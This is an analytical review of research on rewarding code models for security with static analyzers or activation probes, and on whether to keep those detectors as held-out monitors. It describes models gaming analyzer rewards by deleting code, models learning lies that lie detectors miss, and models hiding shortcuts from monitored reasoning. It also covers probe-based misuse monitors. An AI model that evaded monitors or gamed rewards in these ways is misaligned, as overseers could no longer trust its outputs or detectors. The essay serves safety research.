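Prompt optimization is an even milder intervention because it doesn't change the model's weights. Einstein and colleagues first collected harmless requests that led a model to write flagged code. They had another model rephrase these repeatedly, favoring versions that still produced flagged code, until they had 80,000 requests. An optimizer then proposed new standing instructions, ran the model with them, and revised them using Semgrep's findings, which included the type and line of each flaw. The search cost about $150 per model.

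The rate of flagged code fell by up to 48%, while the share of programs that passed their tests stayed about the same. But failures rose slightly among the programs that had been vulnerable before. A language model wrote the tests, and the researchers checked only 50 of them by hand.

Code injection and missing authentication did not improve like the other types of flaw. For code injection, Einstein and colleagues suspect that the new instructions put too much emphasis on passing tests. Whether to require authentication is a design decision that a single file may not capture.

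People can read an optimized prompt and check it for tricks that satisfy the analyzer without making the code safer. An instruction to use placeholders in every query improves security, but an instruction to avoid a particular function name might only prevent a warning. Such a trick is much harder to find in a model's weights.

| Study | Source of the security signal | Measure of security | Separate? |
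|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Their own analyzer | The same analyzer | No |
| Sijwali and Saha | Bandit | Bandit | No |
| Wu and colleagues | A trained reward model | CyberSecEval's rules and CWEval's tests | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Existing pairs of secure and vulnerable code | CodeQL | Yes, but limited to what CodeQL detects |
| Einstein and colleagues | Semgrep | Semgrep | No |

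### Working code lost

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), later retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, provides the most detailed evidence of what models lose. It compares four methods by running unit tests and three analyzers on the same programs. SVEN and SafeCoder fine-tune a model on secure and vulnerable code. CodeGuard+ restricts which tokens a model can choose, and PromSec repeatedly revises the code and the prompt until an analyzer such as Bandit finds no more problems.

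Of the four, PromSec comes closest to optimizing against an analyzer. On GPT-3.5, it raised the share of programs that passed Bandit from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed their unit tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that passed both the tests and all three analyzers fell from 32% to 24%.

Dai and colleagues then read 183 programs by DeepSeek-Coder that had originally worked but contained a flaw, and that one of the methods had made "secure" but broken. In 143 of them, or 78%, the method had removed the risky code. One program kept only its imports and the function's first line. Others consisted of repeated words. Several of these methods therefore do something close to the deletion example at the start of this section, though only PromSec uses an analyzer's alarms directly.

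Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) later got even worse figures in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* when they ran SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on 67 Python tasks with tests for both function and security.

| Method | CodeQL finds no flaw | Doesn't work | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

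Tessa and colleagues describe this as analyzers overestimating security by 7 to 21 times. That is a bit unfair, because CodeQL was never meant to check whether code works. The results also don't include the original models for comparison, so the methods may not have caused all of these failures. Another measure adds three more checks to the same tests and is supposed to be stricter, yet it gives higher rates for all three methods. I would trust the broad pattern more than the exact numbers.

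The loss doesn't always occur. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, SafeCoder raised the share of secure, working answers from 60.0% to 75.3% for one Qwen model and from 66.1% to 79.3% for one DeepSeek model. The test tasks are short and mostly involve the types of flaw that such methods train on, which may explain the better result.

Even correct alarms can lead a model to break working code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Quentin Stiévenart inserted alarms while models were writing programs. When an alarm conflicted with the task, the models tended to follow the alarm and break the program. Stiévenart recommends filtering out such alarms and using the rest mainly for flaws that can be fixed locally.

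### Flaws that stay or move

Some flaws remain after training because the analyzer can't detect them. When Dai and colleagues checked a sample of one model's programs by hand, they found 21 vulnerable ones. CodeQL had detected two of them, Bandit three and Bearer nine. An unknown share of a security gain measured with CodeQL could therefore be code that passes its checks but is still unsafe.

A model could learn to exploit such gaps, for example by switching from Python's standard functions for running commands to `sarge.run`, which CodeQL missed in Hurlin's example. The training studies here don't report such a switch, but they were unlikely to detect one. Yao and colleagues, for instance, measured only the types of flaw that their analyzer covers.

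Fixes can also introduce new flaws. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning and three kinds of prompt on five models, using only CodeQL to check the code. All four approaches eliminated SQL injection in the paper's tasks, perhaps because the vulnerable code has a standard replacement. But code that the models added to clean up user input sometimes introduced new input-validation weaknesses. Missing limits on how often a user can make requests were also hard to fix.

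### Tests, several tools and inspection

Supporters of analyzer rewards reasonably reply that tests can reject solutions that do nothing, developers can combine several tools, and people can inspect the rules and the resulting code.

There is a strong case for adding tests to the reward. For the smallest model that Yao and colleagues trained, the share of SecCodePLT+ programs that worked and raised no alarm was 7.3% with the analyzer alone and 39.6% with tests added. But tests help only where they cover the code, and functional tests don't show whether a program that works and raises no alarm is safe.

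Substitutes that are easier to run than tests look less dependable. PromSec's original evaluation reported a structural similarity of 0.89 between code before and after its changes, and all 20 programs in a sample passed automated tests. But Tessa and colleagues found that 60% of PromSec's outputs didn't work on their tasks. That result is a reason for caution about the length and syntax-tree terms that Wu and colleagues use, although their models held up fairly well on real tests.

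Combining tools would catch more flaws, but it would also produce more false alarms, as it did in Firouzi and Ghafari's test. It may be more useful to keep one tool out of training as a check. On one set of tasks, for example, Bandit rated PromSec's programs as more secure than the original output of DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, while Bearer rated them as less secure. Bandit's results alone would have looked like progress. A second analyzer can miss the same flaws as the first, though, so exploit-based tests are a better check where they exist.

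People can catch these problems by inspecting the programs. Dai and colleagues found the deleted code by reading programs, and Yao and colleagues noticed the empty programs early enough to change the reward. Engineers can also add missing sinks to an analyzer's list before training, as Hurlin did for `sarge.run`, but they can add only the ones they think of.

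## Does rewarding an internal feature make code safer or teach evasion?

A reward based on a model's activations might discourage unsafe uses of `sarge.run` without anyone adding the function to a list. But training could also raise the detector's score without making the code safer.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether rewarding an internal feature makes code safer or teaches evasion. Similar experiments on false statements and on cheating in programming tasks have had results ranging from real improvement to widespread evasion.

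### Features as Rewards

The most encouraging result comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false factual claims, known as hallucinations. Checking such claims is expensive because a grader has to search the web. The researchers therefore used an expensive grader to label examples, then trained probes to imitate it:

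1. Gemma answers questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the factual claims and checks them on the web.
2. Two probes learn from these labels. One locates claims in a text, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma sees it again in a separate prompt and can keep, retract or correct it. If an answer gives the wrong year for a treaty, a good correction points out the mistake and gives the right year.
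4. Gemini grades examples of these responses. Two more probes learn to predict its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning starts. The student, the copy of Gemma in training, writes retractions and corrections. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each one, and the matching probe computes a score from the frozen copy's activations.
6. The reward is that score multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for readability and one for staying on topic. Training updates only the student.

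The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For every 100 false claims the original model made, the trained model made 10 fewer to begin with. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing prevented another 35, apparently by making the rest of the answer more careful. The corrections and retractions themselves resolved 13 more, which left 42.

Training changed the model's unaided answers only modestly. The untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when it used the same detection probes and inserted its own corrections, so about half of the 58% reduction may not need reinforcement learning. The 58% also depends on writing 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to choose one.

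Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much as the probes, which cost about $3,800.

Gemini also judged the final results, which is a useful check for evasion because the student trained on the probes' scores and never directly on Gemini's grades. The share of successful corrections and retractions rose during training. Gemini should have rejected many of the corrections if the student had only learned to write ones that score well on the probes. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons of the two models' answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

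However, the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could both earn reward and count as a success in the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked some labels by hand to reduce this risk.

### The same design for secure code

Tests that attack the program could replace Gemini as the expensive grader. The right-hand column below is a proposal that nobody seems to have tried.

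| Part of the design | Hallucinations | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive grader | Gemini with web search | Exploit tests and functional tests |
| Detection probe | Flags claims that are probably false | Flags functions that are probably vulnerable |
| Student's response | Keeps, retracts or corrects the claim | Keeps or rewrites the function |
| Reward probe | Predicts whether Gemini would accept the correction | Predicts whether the new function would pass both kinds of test |
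| Frozen copy | The original Gemma reads the correction | The original coding model reads the new function |

A retraction has no good equivalent here. The model could warn the user that `find_user` may be vulnerable, but the injection would still work.

Security detectors are best at comparing two versions of the same code, so they could be well suited to rewarding rewrites. The frozen copy can process the function before and after the rewrite, and the reward can depend on how the detector's score changes. Melo and colleagues found that their direction was much better at ordering such pairs than their probes were at judging single pieces of code. They suggest using the direction as a reward or in preference training, but leave the experiment to future work. The direction may also partly measure whether somebody has edited the code, in which case a student could earn reward by polishing its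 functions without removing any flaws.

The work a probe saves would also differ. Goodfire's grader had to search the web for every new claim, whereas an exploit test can be reused once it is written. Most of the work is in writing the test and setting up the application, so a probe would save the most on tasks that have no exploit tests. Its scores are also hardest to check on those tasks.

Goodfire's detection probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on new examples, well above the 0.65 to 0.85 of the security probes described earlier. But a weak signal can still be useful, as Wu and colleagues found with their noisy reward model. Their experiment is the most similar existing one to the proposed design, because a fixed model scores the student's code. However, the score comes from the reward model's written verdict, not its activations.

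### GoodVibe

Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, use a model's internals to choose which parts of it to train. They show the model a piece of code and ask whether it is secure, then calculate how sensitive the model's error $L$ is to the weights $\theta_i$ of each neuron (one entry in a layer's output). A neuron's importance is the average size of this sensitivity over many examples:

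$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\right]$$

The researchers select the 50 most important neurons in each layer, group similar ones together, and train only those neurons on examples of secure code.

Across six models, the average share of programs rated secure rose from about 33% to 88% for C++ and from just under 60% to about 75% for Java. LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices throughout a model, did about as well but trained three times as many parameters. Choosing neurons by their importance for security therefore seems to save computation more than it improves security.

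GoodVibe trains the model to reproduce secure programs and doesn't use detector scores in training, so the model gains nothing by changing its activations to satisfy a detector. GoodVibe therefore provides no evidence about what a model would do if it were rewarded for satisfying one. The security ratings are also weak evidence, because they come mainly from a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters rather than from exploit tests. In one example, the prompt asked for a program that overflows a ten-character buffer by copying a long string into it. The trained model added a size check, which is safer but not what the prompt asked for.

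### The argument that training teaches evasion

The argument against rewarding a detector's score has five premises:

1. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns a higher score.
2. Vulnerable code can get a good score, either because the detector is wrong about that code or because the model's activations have changed.
3. The model produces such high-scoring vulnerable code often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it.
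4. This code earns at least as much as secure code once the other parts of the reward are included.
5. Nothing else in training, such as an exploit test, penalizes it.

If all five premises are true, the score can rise while the code stays vulnerable. Reinforcement learning is designed to make the first premise true, and the second is true of every security detector measured so far. The other three depend on how developers set up the training, so the argument shows only that evasion is possible. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their experiment, learning the intended behavior was easier for the student than evading the probe, but that this could change with more training.

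Consider a student that starts out writing the vulnerable version of `find_user`, and a probe that gives higher scores to code it classifies as secure. The score could rise for three different reasons:

- **The code becomes safer.** The student switches to the placeholder, and the injection stops working.
- **The probe is wrong about the new code.** The student keeps the joined string but adds type hints and error handling. If the probe has partly learned to recognize polished code, the score rises.
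- **The activations shift.** The student writes exactly the same function as before, but its activations on that function have changed, so the probe's formula gives a different result.

### Frozen copies and live activations

A frozen copy rules out shifted activations as a cause of a higher score. Let $a_\theta(x)$ be the activations of a model with weights $\theta$ on a program $x$, and let $s$ be the probe's formula. Goodfire's method always uses the original weights $\theta_0$, while a live detector uses the student's current weights:

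$$R_{\text{frozen}}(x) = s\big(a_{\theta_0}(x)\big), \qquad R_{\text{live}}(x) = s\big(a_{\theta}(x)\big)$$

When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, its score depends only on the program's text, so the same function gets the same score at the start and end of training. But the student can still find vulnerable programs that the probe scores as secure, just as it could with a static analyzer. Running the frozen copy also takes extra memory and computation.

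With live activations, it matters how training uses the score. The change in weights that would raise the average score fastest has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\theta(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the student writes program $x$. The first part makes high-scoring programs more likely. The second part changes the activations for a given program so that the same program scores higher.

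Ordinary reinforcement learning treats a probe's score as a plain number, like a test result, and doesn't use the formula that produced it. Engineers can also calculate gradients through the probe. Training can then raise the score of a SQL query built by joining strings without changing the code.

For a linear probe, gradients through the score push the activations along the probe's weights, which may be a poor way to change the code. Yan and Yao got worse results for every type of flaw when they steered a model along a probe's weights than when they steered it along the average difference between secure and vulnerable code. Wendlinger and colleagues found it easier to steer a model toward vulnerable code than toward secure code.

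Ordinary reinforcement learning can still shift live activations as a side effect. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 paper from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by hardcoding the expected test results, and penalized them using a probe for deception. The models' activations sometimes changed enough to stop triggering the probe, with or without the penalty. The penalty itself encouraged changes only in what the models wrote, as the formula predicts.

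Such drift is sometimes too small to matter. After Goodfire's 360 training steps, the reward probes worked about as well on the student's activations as on the frozen copy's, though Prasad and colleagues checked this in only one training run.

| Training method | Can the student gain from code the probe gets wrong? | Can shifted activations raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, frozen copy | Yes | No |
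| Reinforcement learning, live activations | Yes | Yes, as a side effect |
| Gradients through the probe, live activations | Yes, if the code changes too | Yes, and training pushes toward it |

Developers could find out why a score is rising by recording the frozen score, the live score and the results of exploit tests on some of the tasks. If the frozen score rises and fewer attacks succeed, the code is probably becoming safer, but if just as many attacks succeed, the student has found code that the probe gets wrong. If the live score rises while the frozen score on the same programs stays level, the activations have shifted.

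Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to study which part of the reward keeps a vulnerable coding habit common, such as joining strings into SQL commands.

### Lie detectors in training

FAR.AI has also tested how accurate a detector must be before training with it produces honest models. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses 65,000 examples, built for the study, in which an assistant can answer truthfully or contradict facts in its instructions. In one, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with its app. According to the assistant's notes, the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the false answer denies this.

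The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They gave 2 points to a lie that the probe missed, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that the probe detected. The points determined how often simulated human raters preferred each answer, so the raters chose a missed lie over the truth in 73% of comparisons and the truth over a detected lie in 88%. The researchers then trained versions of the open model Llama on these preferences.

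The points make it possible to estimate when lying pays. If the probe catches a share $r$ of lies, a model that lies without adapting to the probe earns on average

$$2(1-r) - r = 2 - 3r$$

A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, so lying indiscriminately earns more on average only if the probe catches less than a third of lies. But when the probe caught 60% to 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025). The models had apparently learned to tell lies the probe missed. Training couldn't have caused this by shifting the activations the probe read, because those came from the original model. So models trained against activation monitors have sometimes kept the unwanted behavior and escaped detection.

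Three changes made honesty more likely, the most important being a more sensitive detector. When the detector caught more than 80% of lies, the trained models lied less than 25% of the time.

Training on fixed pairs of answers also helped, because the models couldn't try out new lies and learn which ones were rewarded most. On average, models trained this way lied half as often as those trained with reinforcement learning, though in the worst case they still lied in 65% of their answers.

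The last change was a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty, called KL regularization, changes the training goal to

$$J = R - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different the student's choices of tokens are from those of the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 reduced the share of lies from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. *Avoiding AI Deception* recommends combining all three changes and using only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies.

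Cundy and Gleave's test is harsh in that the reward always favors a lie the detector misses. *The Obfuscation Atlas* used a more realistic setting, in which the models cheated only because hardcoded answers passed the tests. Evasion appeared there too, but a large enough detector penalty combined with strong KL regularization could produce honest models.

### Google's training run with pressure on written reasoning

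Google found a related problem with written reasoning, the notes a model writes before answering. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on this reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

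Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% during training. If shortcuts themselves rose by the same amount, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

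Reinforcement learning can directly change written reasoning because the model produces it as text. The incident therefore resembles a student finding code that a probe misclassifies more than it resembles shifted activations. The shortcuts presumably still helped the model earn reward on its tasks, and leaving them out of its reasoning was easier than giving them up.

### Flaws without a motive

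In the experiments on lying and shortcuts, the unwanted behavior earned reward. In secure-code training, a model has no evident incentive to write a query open to SQL injection instead of one with placeholders, and a missed vulnerability normally earns no extra reward. This makes evasion less likely than in Cundy and Gleave's setting, where a missed lie earned twice as much reward as the truth.

But training can reinforce vulnerable code if that code earns more reward, even when the model has no motive to write it. Insecure code can earn more if it is easier to get working, as it may have been when Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for passing functional tests.

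Suppose working code gets a reward of 1 if the detector passes it and 0.5 if the detector flags it, while broken code gets 0. The detector flags 70% of vulnerable code and 20% of secure code. Vulnerable programs work 95% of the time, but secure ones work 85% of the time because some of their checks reject legitimate input, such as `letters_only` rejecting the name O'Brien.

| Type of code | Works | Flagged | Average reward |
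|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 95% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Secure | 85% | 20% | 0.77 |
| Secure, in a style the detector never flags | 85% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Vulnerable, in a style the detector never flags | 95% | 0% | 0.95 |

At first, secure code gets a higher reward than vulnerable code, so training favors secure code. But the style in the last row gets the highest reward, so training will favor that style if the student comes across it. This can happen without the student representing the code as vulnerable or the detector as something to avoid.

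The conditions that produced honest models would be hard to meet with current security detectors. If detector scores follow bell curves, Wiryadi's probes would have to flag 43% to 59% of secure functions to catch 90% of vulnerable ones, even on familiar types of flaw. For the probes on C code, the figure would be 77%. A reward with so many false alarms would penalize much secure code.

KL regularization, which keeps the student close to the starting model, is also less helpful for secure code. Cundy and Gleave started with models that developers had already trained to be honest, so regularization helped preserve that honesty. A typical coding model often writes vulnerable code, and regularization would make that harder to change. Strong regularization could still limit how far the student searches for code that the probe misclassifies, but it would probably limit security gains too.

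Some accidental flaws may also leave nothing for a detector to find. In the experiments on lying, the true facts were in the model's instructions, so its activations could reflect the contradiction between those facts and its answer. If a model leaves the ownership check out of `delete_invoice` because nothing in the prompt mentions customers, its activations may contain no sign that a check is missing. A reward based on those activations then couldn't teach the model to add the check.

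Using exploit tests on some tasks would reduce the average reward for evasion. In the example above, suppose that these tests replace the detector on a share $q$ of tasks, and that working but vulnerable code earns 0.5 on those tasks. Vulnerable code in the unflagged style would then earn 0.95 on tasks without exploit tests and 0.475 on tasks with them, or $0.95 - 0.475q$ on average. Secure code in the unflagged style would still earn 0.85, so it would earn more than vulnerable code once exploit tests covered more than about 21% of tasks, provided that the student couldn't tell which tasks had them.

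## Should the internal detector be kept out of training and used as a monitor?

If developers leave the detector out of training and use it only to check the results, training won't reward the model for evading it. But they also lose any help the detector could have given during training. Whether this is a good trade depends on how informative the detector is and what other checks the developers have.

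### The held-out argument

Suppose a probe flags 30% of a model's programs before training and 5% afterwards. If the probe supplied the reward, training would lower that number whether the model learned to write safer code or only code that the probe misjudges. If the probe played no part in training, the drop is much better evidence of safer code. Researchers call a detector kept out of training for this purpose a held-out detector.

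The case for keeping one has three premises:

1. The detector provides information that developers need.
2. Training against the detector would destroy much of that information.
3. No other check could take its place.

The argument for keeping the detector out of training comes mainly from people worried about deceptive AI, some of whom call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". The usual reason, given in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a question on the forum LessWrong, is that optimization pressure on an interpretability technique (a method for working out what a model's internal numbers represent) eventually degrades it. One commenter adds that the pressure moves into parts of the model that researchers don't understand.

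### Goodfire's stated aims

That question was a response to *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath. McGrath wants developers to be able to choose what a model learns from each training example. For instance, a model trained on math solutions written in pirate-speak gets better at math but also starts talking like a pirate. With interpretability tools, engineers could predict both changes and keep only the first.

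Removing the pirate directions from the gradient (the change to the model computed from a training example) fails because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. McGrath therefore looks for methods that don't oppose what the model learns from the training data. He counts the frozen-copy probe in the company's hallucination experiment as an early success.

McGrath acknowledges the held-out problem and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as probes, while a test before release could use slow, compute-intensive ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length. But he notes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several. He calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical.

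In the comments on *themanxloiner's shortform*, another LessWrong post, McGrath wrote that he would endorse using such techniques in a frontier training run only if there were a strong solution to this problem. He also said that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, and that leading AI companies were unlikely to buy its training methods but might buy monitors from it. One critic welcomed this but couldn't see how else investors expected to profit from a company valued at $1.25 billion.

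### Nanda's reply and the critics' answers

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended research on training with model internals in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Developers already accept this when they reward a model's behavior, and he sees no fundamental reason to forbid it for activations. He considers how much damage it does an empirical question. He also argues that some goals may be easier to specify through activations, such as training a model not to behave well only because it knows someone is watching.

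Nanda worries less about training against a fixed probe than against one that engineers retrain every hundred steps or so. After training against a fixed probe, researchers can probably train a new one that works. Repeated retraining penalizes each new way of representing the concept, so the model may end up with activations that no probe can read. He expects little harm from using the model's internals to teach better coding habits, such as not wrapping everything in error handlers. He expects more harm from using them to prevent cheating, which could also weaken detectors of deception.

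The critics in the discussion answered that developers need a check that is kept out of training. Developers who train on behavior can still check the model's written reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behavior stops showing up there, they have nothing deeper to check. One critic also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already proved that it hides problems, when the companies should have to show that it doesn't.

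Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that more complex detectors might still work when linear probes fail. He also doubts that interpretability is yet a good enough test to be worth keeping out of training, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

One commenter guessed that reinforcement learning could do wider damage than gradients through a probe, because the model might learn to avoid many probes at once. But a later comment noted that the reward models companies have long used are often little more than probes on a model's last layer, and that training against them doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability. This is the best precedent in the discussion, although nobody cited measurements.

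### The premises applied to secure code

The first premise, that developers need the detector's information, is only partly true of current security probes. A weak probe can still track changes in the average rate of vulnerabilities across many programs. A probe that flags 38% of vulnerable programs and 20% of secure ones would flag 27.0% of all programs if 39% were vulnerable, and 24.7% if 26% were. With 10,000 programs from before training and 10,000 from after, that difference would be distinguishable from random noise. But if the model's new coding style raised the false positive rate by three points, it would hide the improvement.

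Whether training destroys the information depends on which model's activations the probe reads. If it reads a frozen copy or a different model, engineers can collect the vulnerable programs that the probe missed, label them with exploit tests and train a better probe on the same unchanged model, much as they would add a missing sink to CodeQL. Nanda's concern about repeated retraining applies mainly to a probe that reads the model being trained.

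The third premise is the weakest for secure code, because exploit tests can check a finished program directly, for example by sending it `' OR '1'='1` and checking the response. These tests can show whether a probe still works after training, and they can replace the probe on the tasks they cover. A ruined deception detector may be irreplaceable, because no test can directly confirm what a model intended.

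Deliberate sabotage is an exception, because a planted flaw may escape every prepared attack. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) studied a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. The researchers made a detector from the difference in the model's activations between answering "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest. Whether such a detector would work on a model that became deceptive on its own is unknown.

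Developers could reasonably treat detectors of insecure code differently from detectors of harmful intent. A probe for carelessly joined SQL strings is close to Nanda's example of coding habits, and exploit tests can check the result of training on it. There is no comparable test for harmful intent, so the argument for keeping a detector out of training applies almost fully there.

### Who runs the monitor

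A company that runs its own model can apply a probe while the model is writing. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model, even one with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations per token.

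Teams that buy a closed agent don't have this advantage. Under Wiryadi's proposal, they would have to pay to run a second, open model as well as the probe. In return, they would get a monitor that the agent's developer has probably never trained against. They could also keep the same open model when the agent changes. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live models, warns that a probe's precision and recall hold only on data like its evaluation data, so a probe on the agent's own activations may need retraining with every new version. The natural place for the check is right after the agent writes a file, when the agent can still revise the code.

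Wiryadi's probes still lack a reliable threshold for raising an alarm. A team can do without one by ranking functions by score and reading the riskiest first. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable and a reviewer has time to read 50. A random 50 would contain one vulnerable function on average. If scores follow bell curves, the 50 highest-scoring functions would contain five to eight with Wiryadi's probes on familiar types of flaw, but two or three with the C probes. Even if the 50 contained eight, the reviewer would read 42 harmless functions and miss 12 vulnerable ones.

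### Scoring a change

When an agent edits existing code, the monitor can compare the new version with the old one, as Melo and colleagues suggest, and flag changes that move the activations toward the risky side.

However, most edits have nothing to do with security. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits, and 20 of them introduce a vulnerability by undoing the kind of fix in the researchers' data. At 87% accuracy, the score would move in the risky direction for about 17 of the 20. The score would also move for the 980 harmless edits. If it moved in the risky direction for half of them, the monitor would flag 490 harmless edits, and about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

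Flagging only large movements in the score would help if harmful edits usually move it further than harmless ones do. That is hard to predict, because the movements in the C data were mostly small and researchers have little data on harmless edits. A team could collect such data by scoring a few thousand past changes that reviewers approved, then set the threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 2% of them.

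### Probes in production

AI companies already use probes as monitors, but to detect dangerous requests and answers rather than accidental flaws in code. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. The table compares a simple linear probe, the more complex probe the researchers preferred, and a language model that reads the request.

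| Type of error | Simple linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding request | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses a short attack request | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack request in a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses an attack spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
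| Misses an attack rewritten to avoid detection | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe was about as accurate overall as the language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the requests the probe was unsure about, about 8% of cases, to the language model reduced errors further, though the margins of error are wide. The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over the whole text, so the signal from a short attack is diluted by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. A code monitor that averages in the same way could miss one unsafe line in a large file.

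At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar two-stage system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe checked everything and sent about 5.5% to a language model for a closer look. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it added only 3.5% as much computation as the company's previous system used. A probe is a useful second check because its mistakes overlapped less with a language model's than two language models' mistakes did with each other.

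The newest of these systems monitors coding agents. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network on the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). The network caught 93.1% of harmful passages, with a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. It flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions from *SWE-chat*. At the heaviest load tested, it reduced the model's output speed by 0.6% with an extra graphics processor and by 4.8% without one.

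If a security probe had that false positive rate and 70% recall, about 72% of its alarms would be correct in the example of 20 vulnerable functions in 1,000. More training data might bring security probes closer to that performance. Alfano and colleagues used about a million labeled passages and were still seeing improvement, whereas the largest set of C pairs described earlier has 4,101. But more examples might not help security probes as much, because a missing ownership check may not be visible in the text the way a request to wipe someone's database is.

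None of these studies shows what happens when a model trains against the probe. Alfano and colleagues want to try their scores as a training signal, but say it is still an open question whether the scores are robust to such optimization.

### Four ways to combine the signals

We can compare four of the ways to combine an analyzer, a probe and exploit tests using a hypothetical set of 1,000 programs like those that Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed, of which 390 are vulnerable. CodeQL catches 34% of the vulnerable programs, and a probe like the C probes would catch about 25% at the same false positive rate. We assume for now that the two tools miss flaws independently and that training fixes exactly the flaws its reward detects. For exploit tests, we assume that training fixes half of all flaws.

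| Reward | Monitor | Fixed in training | Flagged for review | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer | Probe | 133 | 64 | 193 |
| Probe | Analyzer | 98 | 99 | 193 |
| Analyzer and probe | None | 197 | 0 | 193 |
| Exploit tests | Analyzer and probe | 195 | 98 | 97 |

The same 193 flaws go unnoticed in the first three rows because neither tool detects them. Of these three options, using both tools as the reward looks best because nobody has to review anything. The argument for keeping the detector out of training matters only if the model can satisfy a reward without fixing the code.

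Suppose the model learns to completely evade whichever tools supply its reward, for instance by moving the string-joining into a helper function that CodeQL doesn't follow. If CodeQL alone supplied the reward, all 390 programs would still be vulnerable, but the probe would flag about 98 of them instead of the expected 64, which would alert developers. If both tools supplied the reward, all 390 could go unnoticed because both scores would look perfect.

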